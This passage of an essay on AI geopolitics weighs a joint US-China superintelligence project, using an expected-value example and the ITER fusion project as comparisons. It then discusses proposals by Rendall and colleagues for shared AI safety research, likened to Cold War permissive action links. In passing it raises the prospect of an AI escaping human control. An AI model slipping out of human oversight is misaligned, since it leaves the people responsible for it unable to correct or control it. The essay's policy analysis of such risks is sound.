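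A leading state might accept a joint project as insurance. Suppose it values winning the race safely at 100, coming second at 20 and a disaster at 0. It estimates the risk of disaster at 15% in a race and 5% in a joint project, which would be worth 60 if it succeeded. The joint project then has an expected value of 57, and racing is worth more only if the state has at least a 59% chance of winning, provided disaster is avoided. If it put the risk of disaster in a race at 30%, it would need a 77% chance.

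A joint project therefore appeals most to a leading state that doubts it will win or fears the technology. The United States currently seems to do neither. When the leader is far ahead, followers have the most to gain from a joint project, but the leader has the least reason to share.

The leading state has other reasons to accept a joint project. The project would remove a rival's main motive for preventive attack, and partners could contribute money, researchers and materials that the leader lacks. An American-led project, for example, would gain more from a reliable supply of China's rare earths than from stockpiling them in case China cut off exports.

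But the two sides would face different risks if the project broke up. The leader could not take back what foreign researchers had learned. The followers might lose the chips and data centres, because the host country could seize them. Spreading the equipment over several countries would give everyone a little protection but make the work slower and more expensive.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can build something difficult together. Its members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, and they have kept working together through wars and sanctions. The project is many years late, and fusion power is still too far from commercial use for any member to gain much by leaving. But companies already earn billions of dollars from AI, so a joint AI project would have to compete with its own members' businesses or persuade them to stop competing.

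Joint control by the United States and China would still leave other states under technological hegemony. India or Brazil would face two suppliers acting as one, and could no longer play them off against each other. To address this, the project would have to guarantee outsiders access and give them some say over the rules.

### Starting with safety research

Rendall and colleagues recommend more modest measures. They leave open whether states would accept the monitoring needed to enforce a ban on superintelligence. They also note that plans for joint control face some of the obstacles that have long hindered similar plans for atomic energy. They think AI safety research could succeed even if everything else failed, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI.

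Rendall and colleagues would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. The United States and China could then do safety research together, so that whoever first built superintelligence would be more likely to know how to make it do what people intended. If joint work proved impossible, each country could still publish its own solutions. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also suggest steering AI towards uses that favour defenders, though they say researchers do not yet know whether or how this could work.

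Almost none of this requires inspection. A country can test a published safety method for itself, and it loses little if its rival publishes nothing in return. Sharing would also show goodwill more convincingly than a promise of restraint, because it gives the rival something useful. The two governments could start the package while they were still arguing about chips.

The comparison with permissive action links works less well for AI. Methods for making AI follow instructions often make it more useful too, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped turn language models into commercial products. Governments would therefore hesitate to share some of the best methods, and would need to separate those that mainly prevent accidents from those that also improve performance.

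Safety research also does little about one country's dominance. China may fear an American AI that escapes human control, but it also has reason to fear one that reliably obeys the American president. Better control over AI would reduce the first danger and might increase the second. A Chinese government worried about domination would still want access to the best models, limits on computing or a veto over the largest training runs. Those terms are the hardest to check and the ones Washington is least willing to discuss.
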